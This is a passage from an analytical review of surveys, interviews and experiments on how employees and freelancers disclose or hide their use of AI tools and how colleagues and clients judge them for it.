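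People may also be open about using AI in general but hide it on their most important tasks, where a manager or client most needs to know. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for those tasks.

The respondents differ as well. Atlassian surveyed knowledge workers in one country, nearly all of whom used AI, so admitting to it revealed little. The Melbourne respondents came from 47 countries and answered more than a year earlier. Attitudes may have changed in between. The share of WalkMe's respondents who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. People may have become more honest, or sending out a chatbot's draft may have become so ordinary that fewer thought of it as passing anything off.

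The sponsors probably influenced the results mainly through what they chose to ask and emphasize. Both companies could get figures that suited their stories this way without distorting any answers. Janke's article ends by recommending that executives move employees onto "proven platforms that offer governance and automation at scale", the kind of product PagerDuty sells. Atlassian presents its respondents' openness about using AI as a puzzle, because people in its separate experiment thought less of a colleague who disclosed using it.

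None of these surveys measured the share of AI-assisted work that reached someone who needed to know AI was used but did not, which would be a useful figure for an employer worried about risk. Atlassian's question covered managers and peers, so an employee who told everyone in the office but nobody at the client would count as entirely open.

### Why the admissions may be too low

People tend to under-report what they think looks bad, and this social desirability bias should affect questions about secret AI use more than most. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) note that survey estimates of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points. They asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but the students put the share among their peers at about 90%, according to the University of Chicago,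 where the researchers work. The researchers argue that the two figures should be about the same, since every student is also somebody's peer, and they attribute the gap to shame. Other students asked to explain the result mostly agreed, mentioning shame and the fear of seeming incompetent.

As with the Reed College students' answers about cheating, the gap could also mean that students overestimate their peers, or that they do both. The second group of students was explaining a result the researchers had shown them, so their agreement adds only a little evidence.

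A list experiment avoids this problem because nobody has to guess about anyone else. The researcher randomly splits the respondents into two groups and shows one group a few harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week". The other group sees the same statements plus the sensitive one, such as "I pasted a client document into a personal AI account last month". Respondents report only how many statements are true of them, so an individual can admit to the sensitive one without anybody knowing. The estimate is

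share who did it = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it.

If the averages are 1.64 and 1.50, about 14% of respondents did it.

*Hidden Topics* (2026), a paper that adapts the method to questioning AI models, lists two assumptions behind it. Respondents must count truthfully, and adding the sensitive statement must not change how they answer the others. A respondent for whom every statement is true reveals that the sensitive one applies by reporting the maximum count, so researchers mix common and rare harmless statements.

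A list experiment is much less precise than a direct question, because the harmless statements add noise. Suppose three harmless statements are true of 80%, 50% and 20% of people and unrelated to one another, and that 14% of people did the sensitive thing. With 1,000 people in each of the two groups, the estimate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Asking all 2,000 people directly would give a margin of about 1.5 points, if they told the truth. An employer with 300 staff can't learn much from a list experiment.

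Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates and estimated that almost three times as many had cheated with AI chatbots as admitted it when asked directly. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, found a much smaller difference among paid study participants on Prolific. Of the 504 participants asked directly, 11.3% said they had used an AI tool to help complete a study, compared with an estimated 14.2% from a list experiment with 1,996 others. The difference was not statistically significant, and the list estimate had the wider margin of error despite coming from four times as many people. Participants may also have had little to hide, because "help complete" includes uses that a study allowed.

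Sehgal and colleagues then obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 other participants, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them with records of the studies these people had completed. Nobody has managed this with a representative sample of employees. Of the 408, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. About 63% of the people in the survey used ChatGPT weekly. If those weekly users behaved like the 408, at least 43% of everyone in the survey had used ChatGPT on a study, three times the figure from the list experiment.

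Dishonesty is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because the list experiment removed most of the reason to lie. Forgetting is a better explanation. The 408 people had completed about 1,750 studies each, and ChatGPT had helped with only 1%. Somebody who looked up one answer two years ago may not remember it, or may not think of it as help with the study. A list experiment can't detect use that people have forgotten or never regarded as AI use. People willing to donate their chat histories may also be unusual, although that would more likely make the 68.4% too low.

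An employee who admits to breaking a rule risks more than these research participants, who stood to lose only a small payment. The participants also had little reason to worry about the rules they broke. Researchers made payment decisions on 60 submissions that used ChatGPT even though the study instructions explicitly prohibited AI, and they paid for all 60.

Workers may also overreport their AI use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggested that workers may exaggerate it because most employers now want them to use AI, and Imas agreed that the context matters. The same employee may therefore overstate how often she uses AI but hide that she uploaded the customer list. If so, surveys overestimate approved use and underestimate risky use, and the 48% who admitted to the Melbourne researchers that they had uploaded company information is more likely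 too low than too high, by an unknown amount.

### What managers' signals predict

In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) examined what distinguishes employees who use AI a lot from those who don't. Makridis, who works for Gallup among other institutions, analysed Gallup's panel of US workers, with 33,743 respondents between 2023 and early 2026. Gallup asked these workers whether their organization had "communicated a clear plan or strategy" for integrating AI. Those who answered yes were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI at least a few times a week, after Makridis adjusted for age, education and other personal characteristics, survey date, and opinions of the workplace such as trust in its leaders.

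He then looked at which workplace opinions predicted a yes. The strongest predictor was agreement with the statement "I have received meaningful feedback in the past week". Feeling connected to the organization's culture and trusting its leaders were weaker predictors, and three other opinions hardly predicted the answer. Makridis infers that employees work out the AI strategy from everyday communication with their managers "rather than from formal policy announcements".

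This is close to the claim that norms govern AI use, and it is plausible, since an employee whose manager talks to her every week about her work will probably know what he thinks of chatbots. But Makridis had no data on whether the organizations had formal policies or had announced any, so he could not compare the influence of managers with that of policies. The feedback could also have been about something other than AI.

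The association is also small. Employees who scored one standard deviation higher on agreement with the feedback statement were 4 percentage points more likely to report a clear strategy. If that link and the 27-point one were both entirely causal, an improvement in feedback of that size would raise frequent AI use through clearer strategy by about one percentage point (0.04 × 0.27). Gallup's summary of its research lists manager support among the factors associated with higher adoption, but it also lists role-specific training and guidelines on responsible use, which are more formal. Managers' conduct and written guidance may both matter, or companies that take AI seriously may do more of all these things.

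The 27-point gap is much larger, but the strategy may not have caused it. Workers who use AI every day have more reason to notice and remember an announcement about it. Graduates were about 10 points more likely than others to report a clear strategy, which suggests that answers depend partly on who hears the message. Makridis calls this part of his analysis descriptive. For other questions, he compared the same workers over time, and the results shrank. Among frequent users, seeing a clear strategy was associated with 0.21 standard deviations more engagement with their work in the simple comparison, but only 0.06 in the comparison over time. Much of the first figure evidently came from differences between people who report a strategy and those who don't. He did not publish a comparison over time for the 27-point gap, which might also shrink.

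Expected job loss and seniority also predicted use, as encouragement did. Workers who thought AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years were 9 to 15 percentage points more likely to be frequent users. By the end of 2025, the share of frequent users was in the low 40s among senior leaders and the low 20s among employees who manage nobody. So the people whose habits staff are most likely to copy are the heaviest users. If four-fifths of staff also believe that the rules are looser for leaders, as in PagerDuty's survey, leaders' habits could encourage risky norms, though Gallup did not ask how carefully anyone used AI.

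That gap limits what the study can show about safety. Makridis measured how often people used AI, how engaged, satisfied and burned out they were, and how productive they felt. Suppose the procurement manager tells her team every week to use AI for anything that will save time. Her staff would be right to report a clear strategy, and the officer who pastes the supply contract into her personal account would be following it. The same problem appears in Makridis's theoretical model, where workers use AI more when they expect less trouble for their mistakes. That would encourage careless experiments as well as useful ones.

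### What policies predict

In *Chat First, Worry Later*, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) studied written policies instead, and came closer to measuring safety by testing what people knew. They surveyed 224 Europeans who used ChatGPT for work, most under 35 and a third in IT. The data are old for this subject. The survey ran less than a month after OpenAI launched its business plan for small teams, which puts it in early 2024.

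Participants judged whether eleven statements about how ChatGPT handles data, taken from OpenAI's policies, were true or false. Answers of "unsure" counted as wrong. Those who reported a policy at work got 39% right on average and those who did not got 34%, a statistically significant difference but only about half a statement. Both groups scored below the 50% expected from guessing true or false at random. Nine in ten participants wrongly believed that OpenAI guaranteed to anonymize their personal information, which could well make people more willing to paste it into ChatGPT.

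The researchers write that policies improve employees' knowledge, but acknowledge that organizations already sensitive to privacy may both write policies and have better-informed staff. Their measure of policies is another problem. Participants chose from a list of restrictions their employer imposed or answered "no restrictions", with no option for not knowing. The 121 who reported no policy therefore include people who had one and had not noticed it. People who notice their employer's policy on ChatGPT are also likely to read OpenAI's, so part of the difference between 39% and 34% may come from how attentive people are rather than from what their employers wrote.

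Participants without a policy used ChatGPT less often and for fewer purposes the more they worried about privacy, but worry made no detectable difference among those with a policy. Nirschl and colleagues take this to mean that a policy replaces personal judgement with shared guidance. A policy might also reassure worried employees who would otherwise have held back, which is good only if the guidance is sound. However, the difference between the two groups in the published correlations is small enough that it could be due to chance (p is about 0.10 for how often they used ChatGPT and 0.20 for the number of purposes).

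The type of policy also made little difference. Participants whose employers restricted how they could use ChatGPT, for example by requiring them to anonymize data, behaved much like those whose employers restricted who could use it. With only 103 people reporting a policy, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants with a policy did use ChatGPT for more kinds of task, 3.3 on average compared with 2.7. This higher adoption fits the earlier worked example, in which a good policy led people to use AI more and to leak more in total.

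Nirschl and colleagues asked participants how often they used ChatGPT and for what, but not what they had pasted into it. A participant could have known that OpenAI trains on conversations by default, scored well on the test, and still used ChatGPT to polish an email containing a customer's medical details.

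## Interviews and tests of how workers read permission

Freelancers have no company intranet and often no colleagues to observe, so they have to infer what each new client will accept from a job posting and a few messages. This makes their guesses easier to study than those of employees. In March 2023, someone asked on the forum of Upwork, a freelance marketplace, about the platform's position on ChatGPT. Upwork closed the thread after nearly a year of discussion and still had no general guideline in 2025.

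Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers about how they use AI and what they tell clients. They then surveyed 100 more freelancers and 145 clients, collected AI policies from the clients, and had another 100 freelancers interpret those policies. About 79% of the freelancers used AI in their work.

### Silence, deadlines and low pay

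Without explicit rules, many freelancers took a large volume of work, a short deadline and low pay as a sign that the client expected them to use AI. One said that a client who wanted 500 Excel tasks by next Wednesday was giving "a clear green light for AI". Some clients gave a general impression of their attitude to AI before signing a contract, but they rarely put anything in writing.

Freelancers also took silence as permission. One interviewee, who also worked as a teacher, could tell when students used AI and assumed that clients could tell too. If clients didn't mention it, "I assume that's a silent 'yes'". But a client's silence can mean consent only if the client has noticed the AI use. Nearly two-thirds of the surveyed freelancers thought clients could recognize AI use about 75% of the time. Clients rated their own ability at 3.11 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant about half of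 the time. Nobody tested how often clients were right, and the platforms offered no detection tools. Like the managers who thought their negative feedback was clear, the freelancers may have overestimated how much others could see.

A client who notices AI use and says nothing may still not approve of it. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic's AI interviewer conducted with people from crowdwork platforms. One was with the owner of a small handyman business, who had realized that the company's graphic designer was using AI. As Van Nuenen and colleagues read the interview, the owner did not confront her. The owner began wording requests as if writing prompts, and thought it would be simpler to "skip the middleman". The designer might well have taken the owner's silence as approval.

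Still, a freelancer who guesses that a client permits AI will usually be right, since 81% of the clients encouraged it in some form. Suppose that, of 100 clients, 80 would allow AI but don't mention it in the job posting, 10 forbid it there, and 10 would not allow it but don't say so. A freelancer who takes silence as permission would be right about 80 of the 90 clients who don't mention AI.

A freelancer has less reason to trust her judgment about which tasks she may use AI for. Freelancers consistently considered drafting emails a minor use of AI, but clients considered it major if the email was going to a customer. All the clients saw generating ideas as major, while many freelancers saw it as minor when they only wanted early inspiration. A tight deadline also doesn't mean that she may paste a client's customer list into a public chatbot. Some freelancers seem to have recognized this,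 since they typically called data analysis minor only if the data were not sensitive or proprietary.

### Telling only when asked

Sixteen of the 41 interviewees told clients about their AI use only if the client asked, which Hwang and colleagues call passive disclosure. Nine told clients but added reassurances, for example that AI was like a spell-checker and that they made the final decisions. Eight decided case by case, five were open from the start, and three never told clients.

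Most of the freelancers who did not mention using AI thought it was so common that announcing it would be odd, rather than fearing the client's reaction. One compared it to discussing email software with a boss, which would feel as if "either your boss is micromanaging or you are being annoying". Such a freelancer would answer truthfully if asked, so this is not quite concealment. But a client who does not suspect AI use has no reason to ask, and will check the work as if a person had written it.

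In the surveys, 25.9% of clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use proactively, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would. Over half of freelancers (53.8%) and 40.7% of clients said disclosure was unnecessary. The freelancers' figure is hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which only three of 41 said they would never disclose. If over half of the surveyed freelancers would not disclose at all, passive disclosure was not the most common practice among them. People may present themselves as more open in a video call with a researcher than in an online form.

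The size of the gap is also uncertain. Although 145 clients took part, the published percentages and effect size fit an analysis of about 54 clients and 93 freelancers. On those numbers, the gap is between 14 of the 54 clients and 8 of the 93 freelancers, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percentage points. The clients were not these freelancers' own, so the surveys can't show how often a particular client expected to be told about AI use and wasn't.

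About 78% of clients said they allowed AI, but only 66% of freelancers thought they were allowed to use it. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.083). If it is real, some freelancers may be keeping quiet about AI use that their clients allow, like the worker in the earlier model who hides careful AI use from colleagues who would not have minded.

Others knowingly took the risk. They knew that a client who objected could end the contract or demand a refund, and most said they would accept this. But they thought such clients were rare, and AI let them finish more jobs. The interviewee whose words gave the paper its title thought it was better to ask for forgiveness than permission because the advantages were so much greater. None of the freelancers reported a direct conflict with a client over AI, so they had little reason from experience to change their minds.

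### What freelancers make of a written rule

Interviewees said they would follow the rules if clients gave them any. Hwang and colleagues tested how freelancers interpreted such rules, using policies they had collected from clients. Each client had written or copied out a policy and marked what it meant on a five-step scale, from no AI to full automation. Each of the 100 freelancers in the last survey read five policies, one from each step, and marked on the same scale what they thought the client meant.

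The table shows how many steps the freelancers' answers were from the clients'. A positive number means freelancers thought they could use AI more than the client intended. The last column shows the average error if freelancers had picked a step at random.

| What the client meant | Average error | Error from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| No AI use | +0.31 | +2 |
| AI for minor tasks | +0.77 | +1 |
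| AI for major tasks | −0.14 (could be chance) | 0 |
| AI as much as possible | −0.53 | −1 |
| Full automation | −1.40 | −2 |

In Hwang and colleagues' *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, freelancers seem to have read restrictive rules too loosely and permissive rules too strictly. But part of this pattern may come from the scale. Someone who misreads a ban can only think it looser than it is, and someone who misreads permission to automate everything can only think it stricter. *Higher-achieving children are better at estimating the number of books at home* describes the same problem in pupils' survey answers, where a child whose family is at the bottom of the scale can only err by overestimating. Random guessing would produce errors in the same directions as the freelancers' errors, so the directions alone do not show that freelancers stretch strict rules or distrust generous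 ones.

Freelancers understood bans on AI much better than permission to automate, whereas random guesses would have been equally wrong about both. The freelancers may have found it hard to believe that a client would let AI do everything, or clients may write bans more clearly than permissions.

Many of the policies were hard to interpret correctly. Some supposed bans still allowed AI for drafting or administrative work. Other policies told freelancers to use "common sense", or to keep AI away from sensitive topics without saying what those were. Several forbade AI for final decisions, although a mistake in early research can also ruin the final product. Some had probably never applied to a real job, since the survey asked clients without a policy to write one on the spot. A company's legal department might write clearer policies.

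Hwang and colleagues also asked whether each policy allowed particular uses, such as proofreading. Freelancers disagreed with clients most when a policy allowed AI for only some tasks. Clients had said they permitted every use on the list, so here too freelancers could err only by thinking a permitted use was forbidden.

Freelancers were more willing to disclose AI use under policies that encouraged it. But under policies that allowed AI for minor or major tasks, about half thought they had to disclose proactively, while most clients thought it unnecessary. Under a ban, clients wanted to know if someone had used AI anyway, but freelancers often took the ban as a reason to stay silent, because telling the client would prove they had broken the rule. The survey can't show how many would break a ban and hide it, because it let people answer that disclosure did not apply since they would not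 use AI, and it did not ask for their reasons.

Interviews provide some evidence that employees secretly use AI when their companies ban it. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) is a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked for companies that prohibited generative AI. Five of the eight admitted using it secretly, and some avoided leaving behind AI-generated material that could get them into trouble. They had an unusually strong reason to break the rule, because much of the software they needed for their jobs worked badly with screen readers. This sample is too small to show how often bans lead to secrecy, but the employers could not check or correct uses they did not know about.

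The wording of a rule may also affect whether people admit to using AI when it is allowed. In *Wording Matters*, Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identified nine rules that recur in universities' AI policies and interviewed 20 students and 20 faculty members about them. One rule calls it academic dishonesty to pass off AI-generated content as one's own, and another holds students accountable for inaccurate or biased content. Mehreen and colleagues conclude that the first rule can make students hide their AI use for fear of scrutiny, while the second can encourage them to be open about it. They based this conclusion on the interviews and did not observe what students did under each rule.

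Freelancers who had previously worked under a client's explicit AI policy were better at interpreting new ones, on both use and disclosure. That practice may have helped, but Hwang and colleagues did not assign anyone to see earlier policies, so these freelancers may simply have been more experienced or more careful readers. Freelancers' general beliefs about whether clients allowed AI or could detect it made no difference to how well they interpreted policies. When a policy was vague, many relied on an earlier employer's rules, which often did not match what the new client wanted.

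Freelancers' plans for using AI under each policy did not differ significantly from what they thought the policy allowed. Hwang and colleagues take this as a sign that people intend to follow explicit rules. However, the freelancers were asked about their plans right after they were asked what the policy meant, and with no deadline to meet or fee to lose, they could easily give consistent answers. Many employees have admitted in surveys to breaking their employer's AI rules, so people's intentions to follow rules probably don't predict their behavior well.

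### When hiding AI use counts as skill

Office workers have another reason not to mention AI, since hiding its use can be seen as a skill. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 knowledge workers in December 2024 and January 2025, including an accountant, a trainee solicitor and several software specialists. All used generative AI at work at least weekly. One of the two skills they valued most was removing signs of AI use, such as words like "delve", too many comments in code, or text that could have been about any company.

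Xia and colleagues distinguish two motives for hiding AI use. Some interviewees wanted to avoid disapproval. The trainee solicitor kept quiet because older colleagues looked down on AI and would ask why she had not used books. Others wanted better work, and saw their corrections to the chatbot's output as proof that they knew their job and the chatbot did not. A university lecturer used the guidelines for spotting AI in students' essays to keep the words they listed out of his own writing. Earlier research had mostly attributed hiding AI use to shame, but for people like him it was also a matter of professional pride.

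Hiding AI use can keep colleagues from learning how to use AI. One interviewee fixed a colleague's Excel formula with an AI tool and did not tell her how. "She thought I was a genius," he said, and he liked being the person she would come to next time. She did not learn that AI could fix formulas, or how to check its work. A marketing coordinator knew about her colleagues' AI use only because she had seen it on their screens. A cybersecurity engineer thought everyone at her company used AI but nobody would say so while the policies were still drafts.

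The AI use that people notice in documents is therefore mostly careless. A bid writer in the study teased colleagues when she could tell they had pasted in a chatbot's answer, but she missed those who had rewritten it well. A newcomer who judges by the documents she receives may conclude that few people use AI and that those who do are lazy. The new buyer in the procurement office, who watched his colleagues' screens, could wrongly conclude that nearly everyone uses it. Neither would see whether anyone had checked the output against the original contract.

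Removing signs of AI use is different from checking for errors, although people often do both at once. The water company's trainer could delete every "delve" from the chatbot's guide and still leave the wrong dose in. The crew would then have less reason to suspect a mistake than if the text had obviously come from a chatbot.

Some workers are open about their AI use with colleagues. A software engineer in the same study learned in his team's weekly meeting that AI could write tests for his code. In the interviews that Van Nuenen and colleagues analysed, a developer said that his team shared its AI tools openly but "completely hide it from management". He had finished a piece of work in 16 minutes and used the rest of the day to extend his weekend. A new developer on that team would learn how to use AI and also learn not to tell the manager. The new developer would have read the team's norm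 correctly, so correcting misperceptions among the developers would not bring the AI use into the open.

It is unclear how common either pattern is. Xia and colleagues left out people whose employers banned AI, and all their interviewees had chosen to use it. Van Nuenen and colleagues used an AI interviewer to collect people's accounts and a language model to classify most of the transcripts. People may have been more candid with the AI interviewer than with a manager because it had no power over them, but nobody checked their accounts against their work.

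### How far freelancers resemble employees

Hwang and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to more stable employment. They chose to study freelancers partly because companies usually write their AI policies out of sight, whereas a freelancer's client sets the rules and can explain them.

Freelancers and employees have different incentives. A freelancer paid by the job can use the time she saves to take on another job. A salaried employee may only get more work, unless she keeps quiet about the saving, as the developer did. She can't use low pay for a task as a cue, but she can use a short deadline. A freelancer depends on the client's reviews and may have nobody to ask, while an employee has colleagues she could ask, though she may not dare to. Her company may also train her, monitor her laptop and give her an approved chatbot.

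However, employees seem to look for permission in similar places. At several of the Australian infrastructure operators, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard that leaders' enthusiasm for AI had implicitly permitted staff to experiment before there were rules. One leader had used unapproved AI to prepare a technical report. In the study of blind and low-vision professionals, a participant who sometimes supervised other employees had "turned a blind eye" to their AI use as long as it seemed responsible and their work improved. Those employees could reasonably conclude that the rule mattered less than the quality of their work.

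This evidence is weaker than the evidence on freelancers because it comes from people in charge, whose staff might instead have mentioned a deadline or a slow approval process. Hwang and colleagues' surveys also don't clearly separate freelancers from employees. They asked freelancers about disclosing AI use to their "employers" and presented the clients' policies as workplace rules, so some participants may have been thinking of a day job.

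How freelancers interpret silence probably applies to offices better than the percentages do. A company could repeat the last of the surveys to find out how well its staff understand its AI policy. The person who wrote the policy would mark which uses it allows, and employees would do the same without seeing those answers. The company could then compare both sets of answers with its records of what people had uploaded, which Hwang and colleagues could not do for the freelancers.

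## Experiments on how colleagues judge AI use

The freelancers who kept quiet about AI were guessing how clients would react, and employees who hide AI use from a supervisor make a similar guess. If they are wrong, an employer could reduce concealment by telling them what their colleagues think, but if they are right, this would confirm their fears. Researchers can find out which is true by asking some people how they expect others to judge them for using AI, and asking a second group how they actually judge people who use it.

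### Wrong about approval, or wrong about use

An employee can misjudge how many of her colleagues approve of AI or how many use it. If she overestimates their disapproval, she has a reason to hide her AI use. Overestimating how much they use it gives her a reason to use it herself, perhaps in ways she privately considers unwise. Only a mistake about approval can be pluralistic ignorance.

*Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Applied Social Psychology, describes a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with 261, 247 and 253 participants. Participants consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, and this made them less inclined to adopt it. The effects were medium-sized. The researchers attribute them partly to participants' beliefs about how well AI would work for them and how risky it was. People who think others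 are wary of AI may infer that the wariness is justified.

This is the most direct evidence that people misread one another's opinions of AI, but it does not establish pluralistic ignorance in offices. If 80% of a department felt positive about AI and everyone guessed 65%, they would misperceive the norm but still correctly believe that most of their colleagues were positive. The researchers measured intentions to adopt AI, not whether people hid their use or checked the output.

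Studies of how many people use AI have produced different results. The University of Chicago students, who estimated that their peers used AI far more than they did, may have overestimated their peers' use. One respondent thought a small group of heavy users led others to assume that most students relied on AI, according to The Hechinger Report. Participants in a study in the British Journal of Psychology also expected others to use AI communication tools more often than they would themselves, as Setionago (2026) reports in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*.

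Students at a liberal arts college guessed much more accurately. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), they estimated on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork, and 62.0% of the students said they had used it at least occasionally, for any purpose, during the semester. The second measure is looser, so if fewer than 62% used AI regularly for schoolwork, the students overestimated by more than 2.5 percentage points.

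*A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025) concludes the opposite, that computing students underestimate how many of their peers use AI. About 75% of them used AI for homework at least occasionally, while only half thought that three-quarters or more of their peers did. But the typical guess was about right, since half the students guessed at or above the true figure and half guessed below it.

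People probably underestimate AI use they cannot see. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), participants guessed on average that 42.4% of Americans used chatbots to write or edit messages, which the researchers consider too low. Participants thought their friends, relatives and close colleagues were even less likely to do so. If people hide their own use, the true figure is further above the guess. But the participants may have used chatbots more than other Americans do, which would make their guess about the country more accurate than it seemed.

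The results may be mixed because some AI use is easier to see than other use. A student sees ChatGPT open on laptops all over the library but sees no trace of it in a friend's well-edited email. Similarly, the office workers studied by Xia and colleagues noticed careless AI use in documents and missed the rest. This explanation is a guess, because the studies asked different people about different activities. If it is right, an employee could overestimate how many colleagues paste documents into chatbots and underestimate how many of the reports she reads came from a chatbot.

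### Whether colleagues really think less of AI users

The fear of looking lazy for using AI is mostly justified, according to *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025). The researchers ran four experiments with 4,439 participants and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. Dolan (2025) describes each experiment in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

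Reif and her colleagues first asked 497 people to imagine finishing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They were also less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used.

The researchers then had 1,215 other people rate short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, a coworker or no one. The participants rated the employees with AI help as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both of the other groups. This held whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation, which the researchers varied across 384 descriptions. Needing help does not explain the lower ratings on its own, because employees helped by a coworker were rated better. The researchers suggest on a 2024 poster,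 *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, that AI makes it unclear how much effort and ability a result required, and that observers then assume it required little of either.

These two experiments show that people are right to expect a penalty for using AI, but not whether they are right about its size. Those who imagined using AI compared themselves with users of a dashboard, while the evaluators compared AI users with people whom a coworker had helped. An employee could correctly expect her manager to think a little less of her and wrongly expect to lose a promotion over it. The evaluators had also never met the people they rated. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker for a colleague with a long reputation for hard work.

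This is compatible with the finding that people are more positive about AI than others suppose, because somebody can like AI, use it every day and still think that a colleague who let it write her report took the easy way out. Even if a manager accurately reports that 80% of her team feel positive about AI, an employee who takes this as a sign that she can safely admit to using a chatbot for her report may find that her colleagues think less of her. The belief to test is therefore the narrower one about how colleagues judge a person who used AI for a particular piece of work.

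### What workers do when an evaluator can see

Reif's participants rated strangers in writing. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) tested whether the fear of such ratings changes how people work when a job depends on them. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, through a company he had set up for the purpose, to sort 50 blurred photographs each into 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. After a worker chose a category, an image-recognition system gave its own answer. If the answers differed, the worker could keep her choice or switch. Almog told the workers that the system was right 85% of the time. None of them was as accurate without it.

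The job paid $10. Almog promised to invite 30% of the workers back for double the pay, guided by scores from a human resources (HR) specialist he had hired. The specialist saw how accurate each worker had been and, for two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Every worker knew which information the specialist would get, and that the specialist was supposed to consider only how accurately they would do the same job again with the same AI.

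Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when nobody could see it and in 26.2% when the specialist could. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, so they got about 0.6 fewer answers right, on average, for each switch they gave up (2.7 ÷ 4.3). The specialist was supposed to reward accuracy, so a worker who thought only about accuracy had no reason to switch less often when the specialist could see it.

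Almog describes the decision with a simple rule. A worker switches to the AI's answer when

p ≤ κ − λ,

where p is how likely she thinks her own answer is to be right, κ is how likely the AI's answer is to be right, and λ is the penalty she expects for relying on AI, measured in accuracy. If nobody is watching, λ is zero and she should follow whichever answer is more likely to be right. With κ at 0.85, she should switch even if she is 80% sure of her own answer. If she expects to lose as much for three switches as for one mistake, λ is about 0.33 and she switches only when she is no more than 52% sure. Between 52% and 85%, she knowingly keeps the worse answer in order to look better.

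The workers who gave up some of the AI's help did not become more selective about the rest. They spent about two seconds longer on their own first answers, which were no more accurate. Almog then undid a random 14% of the switches made by workers whose reliance was private, which reduced their benefit from the AI to almost exactly what the observed workers got. The observed workers had given up good and careless uses of the AI as if at random, so making AI use visible did not produce the selectivity an employer might hope for.

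#### Reassurance, and a change of roles

Half of the observed workers also read that the specialist had been assured that the workers were carefully pre-screened and had a good track record. Almog expected this to ease their worries, but these workers relied on AI as little as the other observed workers. In a later questionnaire, workers often said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

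The failure is informative about only one kind of reassurance, because Almog's message was about the quality of the workers. He did not tell anybody that the specialist had no objection to AI, beyond the instruction to judge on accuracy. His message was like a manager saying "I know you are all good at your jobs" rather than "I used AI for this report myself".

Workers may have feared a judgement that they would never make themselves, which would suggest a misperceived norm. To check, Almog invited some of them back as evaluators. Each scored 20 real profiles of other workers, showing accuracy and reliance on AI. A high score made the evaluator more likely to be paired with that person in the second job and share in the results, so evaluators could earn more by giving higher scores to people who would do well in it. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one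 point, and an extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. When Almog analysed the 93 evaluators separately, reliance on AI had a statistically significant effect on the scores of 70 of them, and the effect was negative for 69 of those 70.

So the workers expected the specialist to judge roughly as they did themselves, and having just been judged did not make them lenient. This is strong evidence against the idea that everyone privately accepts AI use and wrongly thinks others do not. It is weaker evidence that the evaluators were prejudiced. Of two workers who both got 80% right, the one who switched less had given more correct answers unaided, and an evaluator might reasonably take that as a sign of skill. The scores also reflect only these workers' judgments, not the HR specialist's.

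Almog tried to find out what workers feared their AI use would signal. He offered to post public feedback on their Upwork profiles and let them choose one of three sentences to include, praising their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. When the feedback would describe the AI-assisted task but not how much they had relied on the AI, 11.9% chose confidence. When it would also show whether they had relied on AI more or less than average, 25.8% did. Effort was the most popular choice in both groups, so the second group still feared looking lazy, but more of them also feared looking unable to make up their own minds. Almog had reminded the second group that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers, which probably made them more anxious to defend themselves.

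People worry about embarrassment as well as losing money. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports an online experiment with 220 people that used the same kind of task but paid participants only for accuracy. Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half of them knew that the researcher would also go over their use of AI on the call and compare it with the average. They relied on AI 4.5 percentage points less than the others and were 2.7 points less accurate, although the stranger on the call had no power over them. Participants from ethnic minorities reacted more strongly than white participants. An employer's promise that AI use would never affect pay or promotion would not remove this embarrassment.

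Workers in these two experiments could not hide their AI use, because the computer recorded every switch. An employee with a chatbot on her phone can take all of its help and say nothing, which protects both her reputation and her productivity. The fear that made Almog's workers use less AI could therefore make her hide her use instead. Image recognition is also an unusually favourable case for following AI, since the system outperformed every worker and its mistakes harmed nobody. In other work, ignoring the AI can be correct even when the motive is pride, as when an engineer disregards a chatbot that has invented a reference to a standard.

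### Why silence looks safer

Atlassian ran an experiment on disclosing AI use between 30 March and 7 April 2026. It gave 961 full-time US knowledge workers the same email, supposedly from a colleague, summarizing a business proposal. A short note described how the colleague had done the work. Some versions of the note didn't mention AI, while others disclosed its use with varying detail and reasons. When the note disclosed AI use, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-visibility project and rated the colleague as less principled.

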